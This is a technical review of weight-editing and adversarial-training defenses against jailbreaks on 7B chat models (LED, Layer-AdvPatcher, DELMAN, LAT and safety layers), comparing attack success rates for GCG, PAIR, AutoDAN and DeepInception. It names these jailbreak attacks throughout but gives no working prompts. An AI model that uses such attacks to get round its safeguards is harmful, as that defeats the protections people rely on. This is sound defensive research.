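Developers can decide which weights may change separately from whether the attacks adapt to the model during training. They could therefore combine LED's restricted layers with LAT's adaptive attacks. Running LAT on LED's edited layers, on the same number of random layers and on the whole model would show whether choosing layers helps when the training is already adversarial.

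### Why the published scores can't be ranked

The papers behind these methods don't compare the two approaches on the same model and attacks. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues included an adversarially trained model among their baselines, and the editing papers of early 2025 didn't include one either. *DELMAN* uses LoRA, SafeDecoding and LED as baselines, while *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (2025), which proposes another layer-based defense, uses Self-Examination, paraphrasing, unlearning and SafeDecoding. Papers on adversarial methods have mostly compared them with one another and with refusal training.

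The scores for LED, circuit breakers and ReFAT aren't directly comparable. On Mistral-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 100% to 10.9% with LED in Zhao and colleagues' tests, from 88.7% to 11.2% with circuit breakers in Zou and colleagues', and from 63.5% to 16.6% with ReFAT in Yu and colleagues'. Since the rates against the undefended model vary so widely, the attacks, harmful requests or judges must have differed a great deal. Subtracting the undefended rate wouldn't make the scores comparable, because a stronger version of GCG might also get past more of the defense.

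The results for LAT on Llama-3-8B are an even clearer reason to be cautious about ranking defenses. Sheshadri and colleagues reported attack success rates of 3.3% for PAIR and 0.9% for GCG, averaged over three training runs. Yu and colleagues tested the released model and got 20.7% and 9.1%. The sixfold difference for PAIR, with essentially the same defense on the same model, is larger than most of the differences that would be used to rank defenses.

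LED's scores are also uncertain because Zhao and colleagues may have reused attack prompts made for the original Mistral-7B. If they did, LED faced an easier test than R2D2, and its 10.9% makes it look stronger than it is. A fair comparison would start from one model, run every attack from scratch against each defended version, and use the same judge throughout.

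## January 2025: unlearning in the last layers (Layer-AdvPatcher)

In January 2025 Ouyang, Gu and colleagues proposed Layer-AdvPatcher in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*. It edits the late layers, mainly by training them away from harmful answers, which researchers call unlearning. LED instead trains earlier layers to produce a refusal and leaves the late ones alone.

A jailbroken model tends to open with an agreeing word such as "Sure" or "Absolutely", and harmful content usually follows. Ouyang and colleagues combine this pattern with the earlier claims about toxic layers and conjecture that a few layers favor agreeing words much more than the rest do. Repairing those layers should then prevent harmful answers without affecting the model's general ability.

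There is decent evidence that the first words of an answer matter. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) defended Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, by adjusting only the first two tokens of each answer. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% for DeepInception and from 100% to 4% for GCG. But they also found 31 answers out of 250 in which a model refused at first and then agreed. And SafeDecoding works on the model's output probabilities, so its success doesn't show that words of agreement come from a few faulty layers.

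### Scoring layers by their agreeing words

Layer-AdvPatcher scores layer $l$ by adding up the probabilities of agreeing words and averaging over harmful prompts:

$$S_{\text{toxic}}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} P_l(t \mid X_j)$$

Here $P_l$ is the probability that the logit lens gives at layer $l$, $\mathcal{T}$ is a hand-written list of agreeing words, and the $N = 100$ prompts $X_j$ come from AdvBench. If a layer gives "sure" 0.3, "absolutely" 0.1 and "yes" 0.05, it scores 0.45 on that prompt. (LED's toxic score would take one such word and compare it with the layer's top token.)

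Like LED's score, this one includes no measure of harm, and Ouyang and colleagues report no scores for harmless prompts. This is especially a problem for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which refused every plain AdvBench request in their tests. If they computed the scores on plain requests, as their description suggests, a high score in one of its layers can't have led to a harmful answer.

It's also unclear which layers the method edited. It selects the highest-scoring layer and its neighbors, and the text names layers 29–30 for Mistral-7B and 30–31 for Llama-2-7B. In the anonymous first draft of *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, the scores peaked around layers 30 and 31, which fits. The later version puts the peaks at layer 28 for Mistral and layers 21 to 24 for Llama-2, but it names the same layers and reports the same results for the edited models. The mismatch for Mistral could come from counting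 layers from 0 in one place and from 1 in another, but the one for Llama-2 is too large for that. Either the edit missed Llama-2's highest-scoring layers, or the text names the wrong layers.

### Training a model away from harmful answers

Unlearning needs examples of the answers to suppress. Ouyang and colleagues get them from the model itself. They train its most toxic layer to comply with harmful requests, collect what the altered model writes, and vary the requests so that the examples are more diverse. They call this self-exposure, and they hope it will make the defense carry over to unfamiliar jailbreak prompts. They then start again from the original weights and train the chosen layers with a loss that has three parts:

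$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mismatch}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \sum \log P_\theta(Y_{\text{harm}} \mid X_{\text{harm}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{mismatch}} = -\sum \log P_\theta(Y_{\text{rand}} \mid X_{\text{harm}})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \text{KL}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid q)\,\Vert\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

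The first part reverses the sign of the usual training loss, so each step raises that loss (gradient ascent) and makes the harmful answer $Y_{\text{harm}}$ less likely. The mismatch part makes a random harmless text $Y_{\text{rand}}$ more likely as the response to the harmful request. As in DINM, the KL part keeps the edited model $\theta$ close to the original $\theta_0$ on harmless data $q$.

The forgetting term, $\log P$, has no lower bound, so training can keep lowering the probability of harmful text indefinitely, and something else has to stop it from wrecking the model. R2D2 also lowers the probability of harmful text, but its term, $-\log(1-P)$, stops having much effect once the text is unlikely.

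All three parts come from *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023). A developer who has only bad examples can't show the model what a good answer looks like, so the paper aimed for harmless output of any kind, including nonsense. When gradient ascent was applied to OPT-1.3B, a small 2022 model, the loss on harmful samples rose to about 60 after 200 batches, but the model still gave harmful answers. After about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful prompts with only blank space. In a failed run, it also produced nonsense for harmless questions, which is why the KL term matters. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (October 2025) treats gradient ascent as a simple baseline for newer methods to beat.

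Layer-AdvPatcher may likewise not train the model to refuse, since refusals could only come from $Y_{\text{rand}}$. *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* describes these outputs as meaningless in its text, but a diagram in the draft gives an apology as the example. If the outputs are apologies, the mismatch term would teach refusal much as LED does, but if they are meaningless, it would teach the model to answer harmful requests with something irrelevant.

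### Two measures that disagree

Ouyang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a 2024 update of a 2023 model. They report the ASR and a harmfulness score from GPT-Judge, in which a GPT model rates each answer from 1 (no harm) to 5 (extreme harm). Lower is better for both. AdvBench and HEx-PHI, a similar list, contain plain requests. In Self-Examination, the model checks its own answer for harm.

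| | Score: no defense | Score: Layer-AdvPatcher | Score: Self-Examination | ASR (%): no defense | ASR (%): Layer-AdvPatcher | ASR (%): Self-Examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, AdvBench | 3.14 | 2.43 | 1.47 | 5.77 | 7.69 | 0.96 |
| Mistral-7B, HEx-PHI | 3.00 | 2.59 | 2.01 | 17.24 | 23.79 | 10.69 |
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 3.88 | 3.22 | 1.24 | 41.35 | 58.65 | 8.65 |
| Mistral-7B, PAIR | 4.42 | 3.65 | 1.69 | 62.50 | 75.00 | 16.67 |
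| Mistral-7B, DeepInception | 4.22 | 4.26 | 3.02 | 100 | 98 | 62 |
| Llama-2-7B, AdvBench | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B, HEx-PHI | 1.18 | 1.17 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.38 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B, GCG | 2.00 | 1.82 | 1.23 | 14.42 | 13.46 | 3.85 |
| Llama-2-7B, PAIR | 1.95 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 38.64 | 34.09 | 2.27 |
| Llama-2-7B, DeepInception | 3.10 | 3.26 | 1.06 | 62 | 70 | 2 |

On Mistral-7B, the harmfulness score and the attack success rate (ASR) moved in opposite directions in all five tests. Against GCG, the edit lowered the harmfulness score from 3.88 to 3.22 but raised the ASR from 41.35% to 58.65%. The scores alone suggest that the edit was a modest success, even though the success rates suggest that it made the model easier to jailbreak.

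On Llama-2-7B, the measures mostly agree, but the changes are small. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 104 prompts for GCG, 44 for PAIR and 50 for DeepInception. If those are the sizes, then after the edit GCG succeeded on one fewer prompt, PAIR on two fewer and DeepInception on four more.

Ouyang and colleagues don't say how they calculated the ASR. Their table has the same layout as the one in *SafeDecoding*, where Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals. This method also counts off-topic answers as successful attacks, so Xu and colleagues added GPT-Judge to catch them.

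The results for the undefended Mistral-7B suggest that Ouyang and colleagues also counted successes by matching phrases. Only 5.77% of its answers to plain AdvBench requests counted as successes. If all the other answers had been real refusals, scored 1, the average score would have been at most 1.23. It was 3.14, so at least half the answers must have scored above 1. Many of them probably gave a warning or an apology and then helped anyway.

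An edit that changes how answers open will change which errors a phrase matcher makes. Five invented answers show how this could produce a result much like the one for GCG:

| Before the edit | Score | Counted as success? | After the edit | Score | Counted as success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 5 | Yes | Unchanged | 5 | Yes |
| Harmful answer | 5 | Yes | Meaningless text | 1 | Yes |
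| Apology, then harmful answer | 5 | No | Same answer without the apology | 5 | Yes |
| Apology, then vaguer harmful answer | 4 | No | Unchanged | 4 | No |
| Refusal | 1 | No | Unchanged | 1 | No |
| **Result** | **4.0** | **40%** | | **3.2** | **60%** |

In this example the edit helped, because one harmful answer disappeared and no answer got worse. The ASR rose only because one answer lost its apology. But an edit that did real damage could produce the same totals. If it turned some refusals into harmful answers and a larger number of harmful answers into nonsense, the average score would still fall. We would have to read the answers to tell which had happened.

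The harmfulness score is still the better guide here, because the success rate matches the undefended Mistral's answers so poorly. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) used Llama Guard, a trained safety classifier, instead of phrase matching for its main tests, and describes the classifier as substantially more precise. It also added GPT-Judge scores for finer detail.

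Even judged by its score, though, Layer-AdvPatcher is a weak defense. Harmless answers would average 1, and on Mistral-7B the edit moved the average less than a quarter of the way there for GCG and PAIR. It gave no useful protection against DeepInception on either model, possibly because DeepInception asks for a story, which doesn't have to open with "Sure".

### What the other comparisons add

Plain unlearning is the most informative baseline, since Layer-AdvPatcher builds on it. Ouyang and colleagues claim that Layer-AdvPatcher beats it on Llama-2 in most settings, and they credit the more diverse harmful examples. But their strongest evidence is probably a copying error. They list plain unlearning's result against PAIR as 3.14 (62%), the same as its result against DeepInception, and no whole number of successes out of 44 prompts rounds to 62%. Without that entry, Layer-AdvPatcher does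 slightly better against GCG, ties on AdvBench and does slightly worse on the other two. On Mistral-7B, its harmfulness scores are clearly lower than plain unlearning's except against DeepInception.

In a separate test, training on a larger and more varied set of harmful examples didn't consistently help either. It lowered the ASR for edits to layer 27 and raised it for edits to layer 28. The Layer-AdvPatcher paper suggests overfitting in layer 28, but opposite results in neighboring layers could easily be noise.

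The Layer-AdvPatcher paper also claims that its method outperforms SafeDecoding on Mistral-7B. In its tests, SafeDecoding left DeepInception's ASR at 100%, while Xu and colleagues had used SafeDecoding to bring it down to 0% on Vicuna-7B. The models differ, but such a large gap suggests that SafeDecoding may not have been working properly in the Mistral tests. The paper didn't test LED or DINM.

On Mistral-7B, the main version changes only the query and value matrices in attention and the normalization before it, leaving the MLP, which DINM edits, frozen. (Queries help determine which earlier tokens a token draws on, and values determine what it takes from them.) Surprisingly, when Ouyang and colleagues unlearned every matrix in a layer instead, the ASR was higher than in any other version they tried, whichever layers they chose.

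Gradient ascent may have damaged the model's ability to refuse, more so when it could change more weights. If these layers stored harmful content, changing more of each layer might be expected to remove more of it. However, the paper reports only the ASR for this test, and the ASR also rises when a model writes nonsense, so editing the whole layer may have made the answers nonsensical without making them more harmful.

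### The prompt-based defenses were safer

Ouyang and colleagues concede that prompt-based defenses such as Self-Examination and paraphrasing were significantly safer than editing. The difference is large on Mistral-7B, where the harmfulness score under GCG attacks was 1.24 with Self-Examination and 3.22 with Layer-AdvPatcher. Their claim elsewhere that the edit performs on par with prompt-based methods therefore can't be right.

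Self-Examination, however, lowered Llama-2's average on Just-Eval from 4.44 to 1.69 out of 5. Xu and colleagues had found similar drops, from 4.45 to 2.21 on Just-Eval and from 6.38 to 1.31 on MT-Bench. They think Llama-2 often misclassified its own harmless answers as harmful. With Layer-AdvPatcher, Llama-2's Just-Eval average rose slightly, to 4.51.

But the drop in Just-Eval scores depends on the model. On Mistral-7B, which needed a defense far more than Llama-2 did, the average was 4.56 with Self-Examination, compared with 4.54 for the undefended model and 4.53 after the edit. Paraphrasing also had little effect on either model's score, lowering Llama-2's by only about 0.1 points, but it failed completely against DeepInception on Mistral-7B.

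Ouyang and colleagues argue for editing anyway, because prompt-based defenses leave the toxic content in the weights and because a defender can combine both approaches. The first reason assumes that their edit removes this content, which their tests don't establish. The second is more persuasive, because an edited model can still check its own answers. For a developer who controls how people use Mistral-7B, though, the check alone would be the better starting point. Editing makes more sense when other people run the model and can leave the check out.

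## February 2025: direct edits to harmful words (DELMAN) and a retest of LED

DINM, LED and Layer-AdvPatcher all change weights by gradient descent. In February 2025, Wang and colleagues (not the Wang and colleagues who developed DINM) proposed DELMAN, which calculates the new weights with a formula instead, as MEMIT does for facts. DELMAN ties a harmful word such as "bomb" to a refusal, much as a factual edit ties a subject such as "the Space Needle" to a new answer. An attacker can keep changing the rest of a jailbreak prompt but usually still has to name the thing they want, so the harmful word is a stable target for the edit.

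Wang and colleagues also ran LED as a baseline. It protected the models nearly as well as DELMAN did, but it damaged them far more than Zhao and colleagues had reported.

### From a harmful word to a refusal

DELMAN starts with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and works in four steps.

1. GPT-4 picks out the words or phrases that make each request harmful.
2. GPT-4 writes five sentences containing each word. The model reads them, and DELMAN records the vector that enters $W_{\text{out}}$ at the word's position. The average of the five vectors is the key $k_*$.
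3. DELMAN searches for a value vector $v_*$. If the MLP in layer 8 produced this vector at the harmful word, the model would answer the request with "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." The weights stay fixed during the search.
4. A formula gives a new $W_{\text{out}}$ that turns $k_*$ into something close to $v_*$.

The search in step 3 takes 25 gradient steps and minimizes

$$-\log P_v(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid q)\; +\; \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(P_v(\cdot \mid q_u)\,\Vert\,P(\cdot \mid q_u)\big)$$

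where $P$ is the original model and $P_v$ is the same model with $v$ inserted at the harmful word. The first term makes the refusal $Y_{\text{safe}}$ likely after the harmful request $q$. The second is a KL penalty like DINM's, computed on a harmless question $q_u$. That question always has the form "What is X?", with the harmful word as X. The constant $\lambda$ is 0.0625, so the KL term gets a sixteenth of the weight of the refusal term.

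The instructions in step 2 tell GPT-4 to avoid harmful content, so the five sentences are harmless and $k_*$ represents the word rather than a harmful use of it. The edited matrix will probably respond to "bomb" in a history question much as it does in a request for instructions, so later layers have to use the rest of the prompt to tell the two apart. The search prepares for this with only one kind of harmless question, such as what a bomb is, which is quite different from asking how bomb-disposal robots work. Wang and colleagues didn't run an over-refusal benchmark, so their tests don't show how well this works.

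### Solving for the new matrix

The last step puts all the keys side by side in a matrix $K$ and all the target values in a matrix $V$. The new weights are

$$\hat W = W + (V - WK)\,K^{\top}\,(C + KK^{\top})^{-1}$$

The term $V - WK$ is the difference between DELMAN's target values and the values the matrix currently produces. $C$ summarizes the keys the layer receives in ordinary text.

A matrix with one row is enough to see how the formula works. Let $W = [0, 1]$, and suppose the key $(1, 0)$ should give 1. It currently gives 0, so the gap is 1. If $C$ is the identity matrix, then

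$$\hat W = [0, 1] + 1\cdot[1, 0]\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = [0.5,\ 1]$$

The key now gives 0.5, so the edit gets only halfway to its target. With $C = \text{diag}(0.01, 1)$, the first entry of the matrix to invert is 1.01 instead of 2, so the new row is $[0.99, 1]$ and the edit almost reaches its target.

$C$ protects directions that are common in ordinary text. A small first entry means that ordinary keys rarely point in the first direction, so the formula can change that weight with little risk to other outputs. Real keys mix rare and common directions. For example, if the key $(1, 1)$, which the original row maps to 1, should map to 2, the same $C$ gives a new row of about $[0.98, 1.01]$. The key now maps to 1.99, and nearly all the change is in the weight for the rare direction. The edit would barely affect a sentence that uses only the common direction.

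DELMAN estimates $C$ from Wikipedia text and multiplies it by 15,000, a typical value for MEMIT according to Meng and colleagues. A higher multiplier protects existing behavior more but weakens the edit. $C$ measures how common a direction is, regardless of whether its use is harmless. If the key for "bomb" is unusual on Wikipedia, $C$ gives little protection to harmless questions about bombs.

Wang and colleagues state the problem with an exact constraint, $\hat W k_* = v_*$, but the worked example shows that the formula doesn't satisfy it. The formula is MEMIT's least-squares update, which only balances new pairs against old ones. *EVA*, their 2026 extension of DELMAN to models that also take images as input, explains that the exact constraint is an ideal and that the method uses MEMIT's softer version in practice.

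DELMAN edits layers 7 and 8. The layer 7 update is meant to produce half of the required change, and the layer 8 update the rest. Wang and colleagues took these layers from earlier work on factual editing rather than searching for layers involved in refusal.

### What the edit achieved

Wang and colleagues tested DELMAN on two 2023 models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They attacked the models with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, using all 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 100 each from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and MaliciousInstruct. They used HarmBench's classifier to judge the answers. The table gives the average over the 12 combinations of attack and dataset.

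| | ASR (%), Vicuna-7B | MT-Bench, Vicuna-7B | ASR (%), Llama-2-7B | MT-Bench, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.1 | 6.77 | 23.2 | 6.89 |
| LoRA | 23.2 | 5.64 | 8.6 | 6.90 |
| SafeDecoding | 10.7 | 6.61 | 1.2 | 6.17 |
| LED | 8.8 | 3.70 | 2.6 | 5.80 |
| DELMAN | 6.7 | 6.84 | 0.1 | 6.31 |

DELMAN has the lowest average ASR on both models, though on Vicuna the best defense depends on the attack. SafeDecoding did better against GCG, with an average ASR of 3.8% compared with DELMAN's 7.8%, and LED did better against PAIR, at 5.0% compared with 7.8%. DELMAN has the lowest overall average on Vicuna because of its results against AutoDAN, which succeeded 4.8% of the time against DELMAN, 9.5% against LED and 15.8% against SafeDecoding.

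These scores come from a fixed attack set. *EVA* repeats them and reports a separate test in which attacks were regenerated against the edited models. It also applies the text method to newer models, with similar results on the fixed attacks. Average ASR fell from 31.4% to 0.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.4% to 1.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, both released in 2024.

The effect on utility is less clear. Wang and colleagues emphasize that Vicuna's MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 6.77 to 6.84. But Llama-2's score fell 8%, from 6.89 to 6.31, while LoRA left it unchanged. The rise on Vicuna is probably noise, since the undefended Llama-2-7B's score varied by more than that between laboratories, from 6.55 in Zhao and colleagues' tests to 6.89 in these. Llama-2's loss is larger than that variation. In *EVA*, the edit lowered the scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by about 0.35 points each and Mistral-7B's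 by 0.58, so a moderate loss looks more typical than a gain.

Wang and colleagues also tested seven narrower tasks, including reading comprehension, summarization and sentiment analysis, and DELMAN changed the scores little. Every version of both models is reported to score at least 96.9% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. That is implausibly high for 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so the GSM8K scores probably measure something other than correct solutions.

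*EVA* lists DELMAN's approach as the fastest to apply, at 0.4 hours on Vicuna, compared with 6.2 for LED and 1.5 for LoRA. The LED and LoRA times are probably reused from Zhao and colleagues, because they are identical to the published figures even though *EVA* used a different type of GPU. The comparison therefore gives only a rough idea of relative speed.

### Does the edit depend on harmful words?

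DELMAN was built from HarmBench requests, so attacks based on the other three datasets better test whether it protects against new requests. On Vicuna, the three attacks together succeeded 8.3% of the time on HarmBench, 3.0% on AdvBench, 12.0% on JailbreakBench and 3.7% on MaliciousInstruct. Protection was therefore about as good on new requests as on those used for the edit.

DELMAN's protection also carried over between kinds of harm. Wang and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B for one of HarmBench's six categories at a time, then tested it on all six. An edit for chemical and biological weapons, for instance, also reduced the ASR for misinformation. They attribute this to similarity between the keys of harmful words. When they projected the keys onto two dimensions, those from different categories and datasets largely overlapped, so an edit to some harmful words might also affect the rest.

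A control experiment suggests that the protection doesn't depend on finding the words that carry the harm. Wang and colleagues repeated the edit on Llama-2-7B using the third-to-last word of each request instead of the harmful one. GCG still succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time, compared with 0% to 1% for the normal edit and 39% to 46% without a defense. However, the MT-Bench score fell to 5.09. Tying almost any word to a refusal may therefore protect the model, and choosing harmful words may matter mainly for limiting the damage, because ordinary words appear in many harmless requests.

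*EVA* gives further evidence for this. When Llama-2-7B picked the harmful words in place of GPT-4o, its choices matched GPT-4o's only 54.5% of the time. The average ASR for GCG was still 1.75%, but MT-Bench fell from 6.31 to 5.39. The pattern was more extreme in a model that reads images, where editing the key for a randomly chosen piece of each image reduced the ASR to zero and a score for general ability from 56.9 to 10.4.

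DELMAN's edit may have made refusal more likely across a broad range of prompts, and the PAIR results fit this explanation too. PAIR can replace the harmful word, while GCG leaves it in place, so PAIR should succeed more often if DELMAN works by recognizing particular words. But on Vicuna the two attacks succeeded equally often. A broad increase in refusal would explain the good transfer, but it would also make over-refusal a bigger concern.

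*EVA* compares the KL penalty with two other ways of measuring how far the model has moved from the original. KL gave the best MT-Bench score on Vicuna, 6.84 compared with 6.63 and 6.44. But *EVA* reports no run without a penalty, so we can't tell how much damage the penalty prevents.

### Successive edits

Wang and colleagues intended DELMAN for models already in use, where a defender would patch new weaknesses as they appear. They tested this by making four edits in a row to Llama-2-7B, each for one category of harmful behavior. GCG's success rate on HarmBench fell with every edit, and later edits didn't undo the protection from earlier ones.

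They report final scores for two such sequences. The rows show GCG's success rate on each dataset.

| Llama-2-7B | MT-Bench | HarmBench (%) | AdvBench (%) | JailbreakBench (%) | MaliciousInstruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests in one edit | 6.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Four edits, sequence 1 | 6.35 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Four edits, sequence 2 | 6.64 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The sequences protected slightly less well than the single large edit and reduced utility slightly less. This is encouraging compared with DINM, whose edits interfered with each other on some models. However, Llama-2-7B was the only model that improved steadily under repeated DINM edits, so it may be an easy case.

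Four edits are also very few for a model that a defender might patch every week. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026) used AlphaEdit, another method that calculates weights with a formula, to make many more edits. After 100 edits, the model's accuracy on MMLU had barely changed, from 62.75% to 62.5%. After 1,000 edits, it was 27.5%, 24.5% and 51.75% in three runs. Guessing would give 25%. These weren't safety edits, and DELMAN may behave differently, but a method can look stable after 100 edits and fail badly by 1,000. Wang and colleagues list the stability of repeated edits as a question that needs more work.

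### Why did LED do so much worse in the retest?

In the retest on Llama-2-7B, Wang and colleagues edited the same layers as Zhao and colleagues (4 to 6 and 13 to 15) and used the same target layers (29 to 31). LED protected the model about as well as before, reducing GCG's success rate on AdvBench requests from 39% to 0% and AutoDAN's from 19% to 1%. But its MT-Bench score fell by 1.09 points, from 6.89 to 5.80, while Zhao and colleagues had reported a loss of only 0.07. On Vicuna-7B, which Zhao and colleagues hadn't used to test LED, the score fell by 3.07 points, from 6.77 to 3.70.

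LED damaged Vicuna much less on the narrower tasks than on MT-Bench. Its scores on those tasks stayed close to the original model's, and it kept more of Vicuna's performance on dialogue and summarization than SafeDecoding or DELMAN did. Wang and colleagues point out that MT-Bench uses conversations with several turns, which may explain the difference. The edited Vicuna may also have refused or apologized in response to open-ended questions while still being able to do tasks with a fixed format. Counting refusals among its MT-Bench answers would have tested this.

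One likely cause is Wang and colleagues' reimplementation of LED. They write that LED had no official code, so they rebuilt it from the paper. Zhao and colleagues' paper links to a code repository, though it may have been empty or unavailable at the time. The paper doesn't state a learning rate, so Wang and colleagues had to choose one. They used $8\times10^{-5}$ for Llama-2 and $5\times10^{-5}$ for Vicuna. Those are fairly high rates for training whole weight matrices, and a run that changes the weights too much could produce this combination of good protection and poor answers.

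The choice of model and layers could explain only the result for Vicuna, where Wang and colleagues edited layers 9 to 11 and 13 to 15, none of which is very early. But Zhao and colleagues had tried six sets of layers on Mistral-7B, and the worst lowered the MT-Bench score only from 7.26 to 6.64. A bad choice of layers might therefore lower the score by about half a point, but probably not by three.

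The training data also differed. Zhao and colleagues took their requests from the Trojan Detection Competition, while Wang and colleagues used HarmBench and had GPT-4 write a separate safe answer to each request. LoRA, trained on the same pairs, lowered Vicuna's MT-Bench score by 1.13 points, so the data may account for part of LED's drop on that model. This explanation is less convincing for Llama-2, where LoRA did not lower the score. However, Llama-2 ran with its long default system prompt, which contains safety instructions. Zhao and colleagues ran their undefended models without a system prompt, and they describe LED as working without a safety message. An edited model that also gets such a prompt might become too cautious to answer ordinary questions well.

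DELMAN had an advantage over both baselines because it trained toward one standard refusal. *EVA* later compared a standard refusal with tailored ones on Llama-3.1-8B, and GCG succeeded 0.75% of the time with the standard refusal and 21.25% with the tailored ones. Wang and colleagues did not give LoRA the same target because they expected it to learn to answer everything with that sentence. Still, part of DELMAN's lead may come from the refusal it used rather than from editing words.

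Wang and colleagues also had more reason to tune DELMAN than its rivals. Nothing suggests that they weakened LED on purpose, but their tests of another method show a similar gap. In *EVA*, circuit breakers lowered Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score from 7.93 to 5.98, whereas Zou and colleagues had found almost no loss on the same model. The group's retests thus found large losses with both methods, which suggests that the cause is the settings or the way the group ran the baselines.

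*EVA* doesn't independently confirm the original retest, because it comes from the same group and repeats the same figures for Vicuna and Llama-2. It also adds three models, on which LED lowered utility scores by 0.5 to 0.95 points. Vicuna's drop of more than three points is far outside that range and probably reflects a bad training run. The smaller losses are harder to explain that way, so LED probably reduces utility by more than the 1% or 2% that Zhao and colleagues reported, at least when someone else has to choose the training settings. An independent group could check this by running Zhao and colleagues' code on Llama-2-7B, with and without the system prompt.

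## Where refusal sits in the network, and whether location matters

DINM, LED, Layer-AdvPatcher and DELMAN each change only a few layers, but not the same ones. All the models in the table are versions of 2023 models with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers.

| Method | Layers it changes | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| DINM | The 32nd in Mistral-7B; usually the 29th in Llama-2-7B | Hidden states for a safe and an unsafe answer lie farthest apart there |
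| LED | 2–6 and 13–15 in Mistral-7B; 4–6 and 13–15 in Llama-2-7B | Layer removal, plus some middle layers |
| Layer-AdvPatcher | 29–30 in Mistral-7B; 30–31 in Llama-2-7B | High probability of agreeing words |
| DELMAN | 7 and 8 in Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B | Taken over from factual editing |

(DINM's numbering starts at 1 and LED's at 0, so DINM's 32nd layer is layer 31 for LED.)

The papers introducing the four methods all describe their edits as localized. DINM, LED and DELMAN edit different locations, yet each made models much safer in its own paper's tests, which suggests that refusal has no single location.

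Part of the disagreement comes from the word "where", which can mean the layers that detect a harmful request, the layers that write the answer, or the layers where changing the weights does most to produce refusals. These needn't be the same layers. For example, an edit somewhere between the layers that detect harm and those that write the answer might still make the model refuse.

### Which layers detect harm

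*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (August 2024) gives a detailed procedure for finding these layers. The researchers applied it to four chat models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

1. They compared hidden states at the last token for random pairs of requests. Some pairs consisted of two harmless requests $n$ and $n'$, and others of a harmless request $n$ and a malicious one $m$. For each layer $k$, they calculated how much wider the angle was for the mixed pairs: $$g_k = \operatorname{mean}\left[\angle(v_n^k, v_m^k) - \angle(v_n^k, v_{n'}^k)\right]$$ This gap was close to zero in the first layers, widened in the middle ones and then leveled off. The widening part gave a rough range.
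2. They multiplied the weights in that range by a constant near 1, which makes those layers count for more or less. Then they counted how many of 721 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts the model refused.
3. They moved the upper end of the range, and then the lower end, until the effect on this count was largest.

The measure was the number of harmless prompts refused, because the number of malicious prompts refused hardly varied. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, still answered nine malicious requests whether layers 6 to 12 or layers 7 to 12 were strengthened.

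Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 169 of the 721 prompts before scaling and 297 after the researchers multiplied the weights of layers 6 to 14 by 1.15. They call these layers the model's safety layers, although LED uses that term for layers it finds by removing them. The three pretrained models they checked, which hadn't yet had safety training, did not show the gap in step 1. This is good evidence that safety training creates the gap in the middle layers.

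The exact boundaries are less convincing. When the researchers extended the scaled range from layers 6–14 to layers 5–14, refusals dropped from 297 to 189, close to the original 169. They attribute such drops to dilution, where an unrelated layer reduces the safety layers' share of the total. But adding one layer to nine shouldn't have such a large effect. Strengthening layer 5 probably interferes with refusal, in which case layer 5 matters a great deal. LED edits layer 5 in the same model, so the two methods may agree more than their lists of layers suggest.

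The researchers also tested whether freezing these safety layers during fine-tuning preserves refusal, since fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing even if the new training data contains nothing harmful. They used harmless data in which every answer began with "Sure, the answer is". The share of malicious requests that received an answer rose by an average of 58 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 2.8 points when the safety layers were frozen. Freezing the same proportion of individual neurons that earlier work had linked to safety made almost no difference, and freezing other groups of neighboring layers didn't preserve refusal either.

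Freezing helped less when the new data was harmful. After training on 1,000 normal examples and 200 malicious ones, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 68.3% of malicious requests when the layers were frozen and 93.5% when they were not.

The freezing test is stronger evidence than the angles because it includes a comparison with other layers. It shows that refusal depends on the weights in these layers staying roughly as they are. But a jailbreak prompt, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't change the weights, so the test doesn't show where a jailbreak takes effect or whether training layers 6 to 14 would make a model harder to jailbreak.

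Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, studied jailbreak prompts directly. Earlier papers had variously traced jailbreaks to low, middle and deep layers, a conflict that Gao and colleagues attribute to small samples, typically about 100 prompts. They used 32,507 prompts on Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model. The prompts were harmless requests, plain harmful requests, and jailbreak prompts from seven attacks. When they projected the last token's hidden state onto two dimensions, the jailbreak prompts lay outside the region occupied by plain harmful requests. The shift began in the low layers and was largest in the low and middle ones.

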